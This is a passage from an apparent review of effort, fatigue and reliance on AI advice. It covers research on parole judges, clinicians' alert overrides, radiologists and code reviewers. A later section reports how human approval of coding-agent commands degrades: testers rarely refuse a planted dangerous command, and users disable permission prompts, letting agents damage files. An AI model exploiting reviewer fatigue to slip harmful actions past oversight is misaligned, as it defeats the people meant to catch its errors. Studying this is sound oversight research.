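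Spronkers and colleagues then found that recent accuracy predicted errors better than the average reward did. People were more likely to make a mistake if they had recently been getting most answers right, and the size of their recent rewards did not improve the prediction. The same pattern appeared in 120 practice trials without rewards. People may ease off when they are doing well and concentrate when they notice mistakes, which has little to do with the value of their time. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, because over a limited number of trials, a stretch in which someone does better than her own average must be balanced by worse performance in other trials.

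This leaves the theory with less experimental support than it seemed to have in 2019, but doesn't refute it. Participants may have ignored the amounts on the screen, which are easier to overlook than a physician's full waiting room. If they did, the experiment never changed how valuable their time seemed to them.

### Having no time and having better uses for it

A physician who must act within 20 seconds can't complete a 30-second check. Another physician has an hour for ten patients and could check the advice for any of them, but she would rather spend the time on something else. Both may accept the AI's advice, and a log of their decisions would look the same.

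The two physicians would respond differently to higher stakes. If the stakes double from 100 to 200 points, the check gains 8 points instead of 4. The physician with an hour should now make the check even when a minute is worth 12 points, because the 30 seconds it takes are worth only 6. The physician with 20 seconds still can't finish it, although she might manage a quicker and less reliable check.

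Experimenters who use time limits, as Shaw and Nave did in one of their studies of AI advice, need to distinguish between people who can't check and people who choose not to. A short limit on each decision, if it is tight enough, prevents people from checking, so experimenters learn little about how people value their time. A limit on a whole series of decisions lets people choose where to spend their time.

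In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 180 people classified 30 distorted images with AI advice. They had five minutes for the whole series, or ten seconds per image on average, so studying one difficult image for 30 seconds meant hurrying through others. The limit was meant to make independent work use up scarce time. However, all participants had the same five minutes and only the payment scheme varied, so the experiment can't show how a tighter limit would have changed their reliance on the AI.

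### Workload and reliance on advice

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, varied the workload by having customers arrive at different speeds while workers chose whether, and how quickly, to follow an algorithm's advice. The roughly 400 participants (University of Michigan, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*) worked in a simulated customer service setting for five rounds, and their earnings depended on their choices.

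*Algorithm Reliance* reports that participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the workload was high and when the algorithm was better. Participants with the better algorithm gave customers higher-quality recommendations than those with no algorithm, so using the advice was often sensible.

Workload affects reliance in the direction that the time-value rule predicts, but learning could also explain the effect. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), the effect grew over time because participants with more customers also had more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. They may have relied on it more because they had learned what it could do. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could give everyone the same experience first and then change the workload. If the value of time matters, reliance should change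 immediately.

According to the University of Michigan, participants were reluctant to use the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions, and workers with an algorithm are not always faster. Someone who accepts advice to save time should finish sooner. If she follows the advice but takes just as long, she may be checking it or hesitating over whether to trust it.

Research on older kinds of automation points to a similar effect of workload. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people tend to neglect monitoring an automated system when they have manual tasks to do at the same time. They may be choosing to put their attention where it is worth more, or the other tasks may leave them unable to keep up, as with the physician who has only 20 seconds.

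### Changing the value of the alternative

The opportunity-cost account predicts that people will check less when they have something better to do, even if the check is just as hard and they have enough time for it. A purely intrinsic cost would not have this effect. Neither Snyder and colleagues nor Holstein and colleagues isolated the effect. Busier participants in the customer service experiment had better uses for their time, but they also had more experience with the algorithm and more pressure to hurry.

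A cleaner test would give everyone 40 minutes to review 20 AI answers, with no time limit on any single answer and the same half-minute check available for each. Participants could spend any remaining time on a second task that pays some of them 2 cents a minute and others 20 cents. If only the intrinsic cost matters, both groups should check equally often. If the value of time matters, the group paid 20 cents should check less, and a larger bonus for correct reviews should partly offset that drop.

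The second task would have to stay hidden until people had finished the reviews, because otherwise it might distract them as well as make their time more valuable. The experimenter would also have to make sure that people noticed the rate of pay, because the amounts on offer had no effect in Otto and Daw's experiments.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not settle why effort feels unpleasant, because someone can find checking intrinsically unpleasant and also want to get on with better-paid work, as in the last column of the table above. Kurzban and colleagues claim more specifically that how effortful a task feels depends on the alternatives. To test that, the experimenter could require everyone to make the same checks and ask them how effortful the checks felt. On the opportunity-cost account, the checks should feel harder to people who expect to earn 20 cents a minute afterwards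 than to people who expect to earn 2 cents. If effort is only intrinsically unpleasant, both groups should give the same ratings.

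## Fatigue in professionals who review automated recommendations

A physician with a long queue has better uses for her time, but by the end of a shift she may also be tired. Researchers use "fatigue" for several problems that affect people who make many decisions in a row. In decision fatigue, people's choices get worse as they make more of them. In alert fatigue, people respond to warnings less often after receiving many. In vigilance decline, people miss more signals the longer they watch, as a guard might when almost nothing happens on the screen.

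In the model that weighs effort against expected benefit, tiredness may increase the effort of checking, while a history of false alarms lowers the expected benefit. In an invented example, a physician loses 100 points if she ignores a real danger. Reading an alert properly takes 2 points of effort when she is rested and 4 when she is tired.

| Share of alerts that matter | Value of reading one | Rested | Tired |
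|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points | Read | Read |
| 3% | 3 points | Read | Dismiss |
| 1% | 1 point | Dismiss | Dismiss |

The middle row is the only one in which rest changes whether the reviewer reads the alerts. When 1% of alerts matter, she dismisses them even when she is rested. If the hospital removed 90% of the false alerts from that system, about one in 11 of the remaining alerts would matter, and she would read them even when tired.

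### Parole judges before and after a break

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence for decision fatigue. It analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

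Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fell back on the default, which was to deny the request and leave things as they were. Denial also seems to have taken less work. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

The critics Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

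Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar drop in favorable rulings before a break. His simulated judge avoids starting a long case just before a break. Favorable rulings take longer, so they are less likely to fit in the remaining time. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavorable cases would fit, but only 12% of the favorable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favorable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that fit would get one.

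This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed the guessing from his simulation, the decline shrank to roughly 15%. Even that decline depended on the original analysis leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting and included those last cases. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. Differences in legal representation did not explain the decline, and there was little sign that judges planned around their breaks. Two of the four researchers also wrote the 2011 paper, so this is not an independent replication, but it suggests that the decline is real and about half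 as large as it first appeared.

From the new data, the researchers also estimate that each additional percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole lowered his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points, so the extra denials in the later rulings probably did not prevent crime in the long run. The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Meier and colleagues mention mental fatigue, hunger and bad moods.

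### The failed replications of ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on ego depletion, the older idea that self-control uses up a mental resource. In a typical experiment, some participants start with a task that requires self-control, such as the Stroop task, and others start with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, and the first group should do worse if the idea is right.

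An early analysis of 198 such comparisons found a medium-sized effect. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a later analysis of the same studies found strong signs that researchers had mainly published studies that found an effect, and the effect disappeared when the analysis corrected for this. Then 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with more than 2,100 people and found almost no difference between the groups (0.04 standard deviations). *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another large project that failed to find the effect.

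Some researchers still think it is an open question whether ego depletion exists. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the first task used by the 23 laboratories was too weak. In the original version, people got into the habit of crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to resist it under more complicated rules. The laboratories skipped the habit-forming step, so participants had less to resist. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, make a similar complaint about a later test at several sites.

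Under the expected value of control theory, tiredness could make people less willing to exert control without making them less able to, so the theory can explain fatigue without assuming a resource that runs out. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, found that people were more averse to physical effort after tiring exertion. There is less evidence for mental effort. In 2018, *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* noted that studies had found such a shift after physical exertion and sleep loss, but not yet after mental work.

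### Clinicians late in the day

Several studies have found that clinicians decide differently as the day goes on. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes one study where physicians prescribed more antibiotics later in their shifts and another where they prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Researchers usually interpret prescribing as the easier choice because it satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. In a Swedish orthopedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20% of those they saw last.

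These comparisons can mislead because the mix of patients may also change during the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, compared with about half an hour and four calls for the others.

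Andersson and colleagues also treated fatigue as an increase in the effort of processing information. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a given type of call and, to be safe, would rate callers as more urgent. They specified both predictions and the analysis before they had access to the data.

Neither prediction held. The morning nurses' odds of giving their usual rating were only 7% higher than the afternoon nurses' (95% interval: 6% lower to 20% higher), and the two groups' urgency ratings were almost the same. A comparison of calls before and after breaks also showed no sign of fatigue. In all four main tests, the data favored no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1.

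Comparing ratings by time of day alone would have suggested the opposite. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about 8 a.m. and 21.1% at about midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different people call at night, when clinics are closed. Differences between patients at different times of day could also affect the results of the antibiotic and opioid studies.

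The nurses may not have been very tired, since nobody asked them how tired they were. They also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have limited how much their effort could vary. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, however, reports evidence of decision fatigue among bank credit officers, who received their cases in an effectively random order. Still, the Swedish results make it hard to believe that a normal day's work reliably makes professionals' decisions worse.

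### Why clinicians override alerts

Hospital software warns physicians about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and physicians usually dismiss the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% for the share that clinicians override. Many of these overrides are reasonable. For example, a physician renewing a prescription may be warned about a drug combination her patient has taken safely for years.

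Ancker and colleagues investigated why clinicians override automated recommendations, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

| Possible cause | What the records showed for reminders |
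|---|---|
| More patients or visits per year | No clear association with acceptance |
| More reminders per visit | 30% lower acceptance for each additional reminder |
| More repeats for the same patient | 10% lower acceptance for each 5-point rise in the share of repeats |
| Growing used to a new reminder | No general decline over time in six new reminders |

The association with repeats fits the theory that physicians learn when an alert is worth reading. A repeated alert seldom tells a physician anything new, so it resembles a false alarm. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient in the same year. When they had accepted it the first time, they overrode 58.4%. (Repeats could also simply reflect a clinician's settled judgment about that patient.)

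The number of reminders per visit is harder to interpret. A physician with five reminders on her screen needs more effort to read them, but she may also expect each one to matter less. Sicker patients also trigger more reminders and leave the physician less time to read them.

The lack of an association with workload is compatible with the idea that people check less when their time is worth more. Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year but had no data on time pressure, so they could not tell whether a physician was rushed when an alert appeared. Their result is also compatible with people growing used to alerts. They cite another study in which physicians' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

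If false alarms are the main problem, removing them should help more than shorter shifts. The evidence for this is modest. Pharmacists at one hospital overrode 93% of alerts before it removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Part of that drop is automatic, because the remaining alerts were more often worth attention. Physicians who have learned to ignore a system may also take a while to notice that it has improved.

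People can ignore alerts without being tired, and in that case rest would not make them pay more attention. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue in Hospitals*, an interview study of hospital staff, some participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts.

### Long watches with few signals

An alert shows a physician where to look, but people who monitor a process have to notice problems themselves, and they get worse at it over time. In laboratory studies from 1948 onwards, Norman Mackworth found that people detected fewer brief signals the longer they kept watch.

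Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review two explanations from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well people can tell signals from other events and how much evidence they need to report one. A tired observer may become less able to tell the difference, or she may tell it as well as before but need stronger evidence to report a signal. Both could happen at once.

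False reports help show whether an observer who misses more signals has become more cautious or worse at telling signals from harmless events. Suppose she starts by reporting 80% of real signals and 10% of harmless events, and an hour later reports only 60% of the signals. If she now also reports only 3% of the harmless events, her ability is about the same, but she has become more cautious. If she still reports 10%, her ability has declined.

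In the cost-benefit model, a loss of ability lowers efficacy, so a larger bonus for vigilance might achieve little, while a break or a change of task might help. Greater caution could be a reasonable response to learning that signals are rare. In that case, planted signals may help more than a break, like the planted failures that made engineering students monitor more closely. The problem is likely to spread with automation. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns operators from active controllers into supervisors of systems that rarely fail.

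### The default response depends on the interface

A tired or unconvinced reviewer does whatever takes the least effort, and the interface often determines what that is. Suppose an AI detects that a physician is about to prescribe too high a dose. It could show a warning that she can dismiss with one click, or it could fill in a lower dose for her to sign. If she takes the easiest option, she rejects the advice in the first interface and accepts it in the second, although the AI and her opinion of it are the same in both.

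If the AI is right 90% of the time, she will end up with the wrong dose in 90% of these cases with the pop-up and in 10% with the pre-filled dose. An experimenter would report complete underreliance with the pop-up and complete overreliance with the pre-filled dose. So there is no general answer to whether fatigue makes people follow AI advice more or less.

The default can also be to act. A physician with an insistent patient may default to writing a prescription, whereas the parole judges defaulted to leaving a prisoner where he was.

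A recommendation that is already in place can strongly influence even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

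Accepting a suggested rating and dismissing a drug alert both take less effort than the alternative. But the two results come from different people doing different work, and neither study compared tired participants with rested ones. A direct test would present the same recommendations as pop-ups and as pre-filled answers, at the start and end of a shift. If tiredness makes people more averse to effort, they should become more likely to dismiss the pop-ups and to accept the pre-filled answers.

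### Radiologists and programmers who review AI output

People who review AI output at work adjust their effort to what the AI tells them. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The shorter times look more like a response to a lower expected payoff than like fatigue. Some of the difference may arise because normal examinations are easier to read.

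Code review provides better evidence of how scrutiny changes with volume. AI coding agents now submit changes to shared software projects, and human reviewers decide whether to approve them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of such changes over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

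From January to June 2025, approval of the agents' changes rose, while approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. The reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes hardly varied, so smaller submissions don't explain the rise.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think reviewers fell into a habit of approving. They reason that people who had rationally come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But under the cost-benefit model, someone who correctly believes errors have become rarer should check less. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The companies updated the agents during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so we can't tell from the results whether reviewers became careless or correctly judged that the code needed less checking.

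Coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands on a programmer's computer, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Each request interrupts work that a single click will resume. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

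Most of the commands people are asked to approve are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading them. Anthropic therefore had a research firm replace one request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that replaces most of these requests, and the check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. Both are reasons for caution about the 13.6%, but they don't obviously explain the decline over a session.

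Either tiredness or learning could explain why testers read later requests less carefully. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one command in ten to be dangerous and gives this belief the weight of ten observations. Under the rule for combining what people hear about an AI with what they see, she will expect fewer than one in 50 to be dangerous after seeing 50 harmless commands. She would then have much less reason to read the next request, however alert she felt. A 15-minute break after the fiftieth request should restore her attention if she is tired, but should do little if she has learned that reading requests is rarely useful.

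Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving as possible reasons for repeated approval, but the interviews do not establish whether fatigue was a cause.

Some approval requests are also hard to judge even when the reviewer is rested. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command can run a long script, so reading it carefully may reveal nothing. Users in these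 31 cases needed more informative requests, because neither rest nor fewer false alarms would have shown them the danger.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking for approval more often can even make a system less safe. This could happen at the rates from Anthropic's test. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous commands in a day, and a reviewer catches 17% of those in her first 50 requests and 5% of later ones. If the system sends her 50 requests that include eight of these commands, she will catch 1.4 of them on average. If it sends her 500 requests that include all ten, spread evenly through the day, she will catch 0.6.

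## How effort can become rewarding

In all the explanations so far, mental effort has been something a physician would rather avoid. But people do crosswords, practise the piano and climb mountains without pay, partly because these things are hard.

In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that a theory that treats effort only as a cost can't explain how effort can become rewarding. They include the expected value of control, which Shenhav helped originate, among the models that need to change.

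Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people and animals usually choose the easier of two equally rewarding tasks. But people will also pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for identical furniture that an expert assembled. They give more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is available for free.

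In most of these cases, effort makes people value the result more, but usually only after they have done the work, which does little to explain why anyone would start checking. A physician may be proud of a diagnosis she worked hard on, but the reward can affect her decision to check only if it comes from the effort itself or from looking forward to it. Inzlicht and colleagues say there is less evidence for that. Some of the animal evidence is also in doubt. An abstract on Behaviorist Book Club reports six failed attempts to replicate a finding that pigeons prefer signals they had to work harder for.

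A review described by Neuroscience News goes further and argues that people avoid wasted effort, not effort itself. One of its arguments is that people prefer easy options only when the rewards are equal. That is weak evidence against effort costs, because a small cost would also decide the choice only when the rewards were about equal. A cost-only theory has more trouble explaining why people often prefer an active task to sitting idle, unless boredom is also a cost.

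### Learned industriousness

Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that people learn to like effort as a dog learns to like a bell that announces food. The feeling of effort is unpleasant at first, but if a reward repeatedly follows it, it takes on some of the reward's value and becomes less unpleasant. Different kinds of hard work feel somewhat alike, so the change carries over to other tasks. The person then works harder at those tasks and more often chooses a hard task with a large reward over an easy one with a small reward.

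Conversely, rewarding people for low effort makes it more attractive and reduces the value they had learned to attach to high effort.

In one of Eisenberger's experiments, some students solved difficult anagrams. Students in a comparison group had the same pattern of successes and failures, but they succeeded only on easy anagrams and failed only on impossible ones. The first group later persisted longer with unsolvable visual puzzles. In another experiment, schoolchildren could copy nonsense words for a large payment or wait without working for a small one. Children who had spent several days earning money for demanding counting, memory and matching tasks chose the copying more often than before. Children who had earned money for easy versions of the tasks did not change their choices.

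These results don't establish that effort had become rewarding. A student who has solved hard anagrams may just expect effort to bring success on other hard puzzles, and the theory already allows for that kind of learning. The children could still earn more by working. A stricter test would be to reward people for effort, then check whether they choose hard work when it earns them nothing.

### Paying for effort instead of performance

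Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, ran such a test with 121 people in a laboratory. Participants first did 15 rounds of the N-back task, which tests memory for recent letters, and earned between 1 and 60 cents a round. One group earned more when the round was harder and when their hearts responded more strongly, which is a sign of effort. The other group received random payments from the same range. Both groups only had to get at least half of the answers right.

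Everyone then did 50 addition problems and could choose from five levels of difficulty. They knew they would get no money or feedback, and the experimenter had told them nobody could see their screen. Those who had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group. The difference was significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at math (p = 0.029), but not quite significant without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

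Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments, where they couldn't measure heart activity and paid the first group according to difficulty alone. The table shows how much harder that group's choices were, in standard deviations.

| Online experiment | People | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 0.23 (−0.03 to 0.49) |
| 2 | 255 | 0.04 (−0.21 to 0.29) |
| 3 | 241 | 0.29 (0.03 to 0.54) |
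| 4 | 233 | 0.21 (−0.04 to 0.47) |
| 5 | 500 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.46) |
| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.33) |

The evidence for the combined effect is fairly convincing, but the effect is small. If choices follow a bell curve, a random person from the group paid for effort would choose harder problems than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time. Both groups were equally accurate on problems of the same difficulty, so the group paid for effort didn't stop trying after choosing harder problems.

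Clay and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to associate reward with demanding tasks rather than with effort itself, and may have kept choosing such tasks out of a short-lived habit. Even in the laboratory, most of the variation in pay came from the difficulty of the round. Participants earned 1 to 5 cents for the easiest rounds and 40 to 60 cents for the hardest.

The comparison group's choices are also hard to explain if effort is only something to avoid. Its members had nothing to gain from harder sums, so they should all have chosen level 1, but in the laboratory they averaged almost 3. Perhaps easy sums bored them, or they wanted to test themselves. Either way, they found some value in harder work without any training, and the training added about a quarter of a level.

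### Follow-up studies

In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) repeated the laboratory training with 194 people to test whether they would enjoy effort afterwards. The team, which overlaps with Clay's, improved the comparison by giving both groups the same payments, but in random order for one group. The researchers then assigned easy and hard math problems, so the study did not retest people's choices.

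The muscle that produces a smile was more active in the group paid for effort after hard problems, but not before or during them. Activity in the frowning muscle did not differ between the groups at any point. The groups also gave similar ratings of how much they wanted to do the problems and how much they liked doing them. For both ratings, the data favored the absence of a group difference by more than 600 to 1. Kraus and colleagues interpret the muscle activity as pleasure, partly because it went with higher liking ratings within the group paid for effort. But if the training had made effort noticeably more enjoyable, that group should have given higher ratings overall.

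*An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* reports no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort or in how hard they worked on a different task. Results from physical training may not generalize well to mental work, but this training lasted far longer than the 12 to 15 minutes in Clay's experiments.

### Adding a reward for effort to the equation

Inzlicht and colleagues show two ways to include these effects in the theory. One gives effort a reward as well as a cost:

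Value(effort) = Reward(effort) − Cost(effort)

The other makes a result more valuable the harder a person worked for it:

New value of outcome = Value(outcome) + w × effort × Value(outcome)

Here w is how strongly effort magnifies the result. It makes success sweeter and failure more bitter.

In the worked example on how much to check, the stakes were 100 points, each unit of checking took 2 points of effort, and the person could catch every error. Suppose she also gets 1 point of enjoyment from each unit of checking.

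| AI accuracy | Best intensity without enjoyment | Wrong decisions | Best intensity with enjoyment | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.61 | 2% | 2.30 | 1% |
| 98% | 0 | 2% | 0.69 | 1% |
| 99% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The enjoyment is enough to make her check the 98% accurate AI but not the 99% accurate one.

She would behave the same way if she got no enjoyment from checking but found it half as unpleasant. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases only when the enjoyment outweighs the unpleasantness. When there is nothing to gain, someone who enjoys effort on balance will choose a harder task, while someone who only finds it less unpleasant will still choose the easy one. This is why it matters that Clay's participants chose their problems without pay.

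Changing the stakes would help distinguish Inzlicht's two versions. The enjoyment in the table is worth 1 point per unit of checking regardless of the stakes, while a bonus attached to the result shrinks as the stakes fall and disappears when the result has no value.

These additions make it even harder to infer effort costs from behavior, because a researcher can now also attribute a physician's checking to enjoyment of effort. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) note that earlier studies found several shapes for the relationship between effort and value, including straight lines and curves. A researcher who can pick the shape after seeing the data will always find one that fits.

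To keep the theory testable, researchers have to base the size of the reward on something they know in advance, such as how a person has been paid for effort in the past. Clay's prediction would have failed if the two groups had chosen equally hard problems.

### Need for cognition

A personality questionnaire could also provide that information by measuring need for cognition, a stable trait that describes how much people seek out and enjoy demanding thought. *Cognitive effort investment* describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which people higher in this trait needed less extra reward to take on mental work. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* links the trait to how much relief people feel when they avoid such work.

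Need for Cognition is a less reliable predictor of how people respond to rewards. *Cognitive capacity limitations and Need for Cognition differentially predict reward-induced cognitive effort* (Sandra and Otto, 2018) linked the trait to how much extra effort people make when they can earn more. In 2025, Molden failed to replicate the main result with new data.

There is little evidence on whether the trait matters with AI advice, and the maze studies were inconclusive. People who like thinking in general may not like proofreading an AI's answers. Someone who loves chess can still find it tedious to look up citations. A questionnaire about how people think when they use AI, like the one Lau and colleagues developed, may therefore predict checking better than a measure of the general trait.

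### Could people learn to enjoy checking?

Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and a reviewer who checks every answer gets credit only when she finds an error. Her effort goes unrewarded 49 times out of 50. Accepting the advice takes almost no effort and usually turns out well. If Eisenberger is right, she should come to find checking more unpleasant and accepting more attractive, even if she knows exactly how often the AI is wrong.

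A radiologist's employer could reward careful checks whether or not they find anything. For example, she might get credit for comparing the AI's reading with the patient's previous scan, even when the two agree. If learned industriousness applies, she might later check more carefully even when she gets no credit.

Applying Clay's findings to AI advice is an extrapolation, because the participants did memory tasks and sums and had no advice to check. The closest result is from *Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy*, which reports that rewards tied to people's judgments of their own learning improved both the judgments and the learning. This result doesn't show that people came to like checking anyone else's answers.

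Eisenberger's experiments suggest that an employer would have to choose carefully what to reward. Children who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading fast wrote stories faster. Rewarding people for the number of checks they do might therefore teach them to check quickly instead of carefully. Students who trained on three kinds of problem later wrote longer and better essays than students who did the same amount of training on one kind, so it may help to reward checks of several kinds of advice.

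The habit might also be limited to the person or system that rewarded it. In another experiment, one researcher required five answers per picture puzzle and a second required only one. Students later wrote longer and better essays when the more demanding researcher assigned them. A radiologist could similarly become careful with one AI system but remain careless with others.

Payment can also backfire, as Clay and colleagues point out, because people may lose interest in a task when payment for it stops. This is why they looked for the effect on a different task. A hospital that pays for checks and then stops might get fewer checks of the same kind than before.

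An easy alternative is another obstacle. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, people are less willing to join a demanding fundraiser when it is clear that they can support the same cause without effort. A person with AI advice always has such an alternative.

An experiment could test the idea directly by having participants review AI answers and earn money either for thorough checks or at random, with the same total for both groups. They would then review answers from a different AI on a different subject, without pay, while the software recorded which evidence they opened. The researchers would also need to plant errors to check that people were examining the evidence and not just clicking on it.

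Even if this worked, it might not benefit the reviewer's employer. A person who enjoys checking may spend an hour on advice that is almost never wrong and will raise false alarms.

### Giving up more easily after using AI

AI that does the hard part of a task could instead teach people that success takes little effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people give up sooner after working with AI. In three experiments, some participants could ask a chatbot for answers while they worked on fractions or reading questions, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip. Pay did not depend on the answers.

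| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

All of the differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.239). That experiment was the largest and had better controls than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems. Weaker participants could meet that threshold with the chatbot's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened participants with a test they took without AI.

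In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had mainly asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the skipping.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may get used to instant answers, so that ordinary work feels harder, or they may never find out what they can do alone. In the theory's terms, the first would raise the effort cost and the second would lower perceived efficacy.

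A simpler possibility is that people who had used the chatbot had practised less. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, but under the expected value of control, someone who is less likely to succeed has less reason to try. The figures in the table fit this explanation, because people who had used AI did worse even on the problems they attempted. In the first experiment, they solved about 71% of those problems, while the others solved 83% of theirs. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third.

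In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Shang Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that also looks more like a loss of practice than a loss of motivation. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles, and for some of them an AI would reveal part of the solution for a small deduction from their points. After the AI was gone, people who had been offered its help for the smallest deduction were as accurate as those who had never had it, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. They could earn a bonus for each correct solution, and they evidently still tried. The people who improved most had spent more of their time working alone before asking for help, though this is only a correlation.

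### Motivation after working with AI

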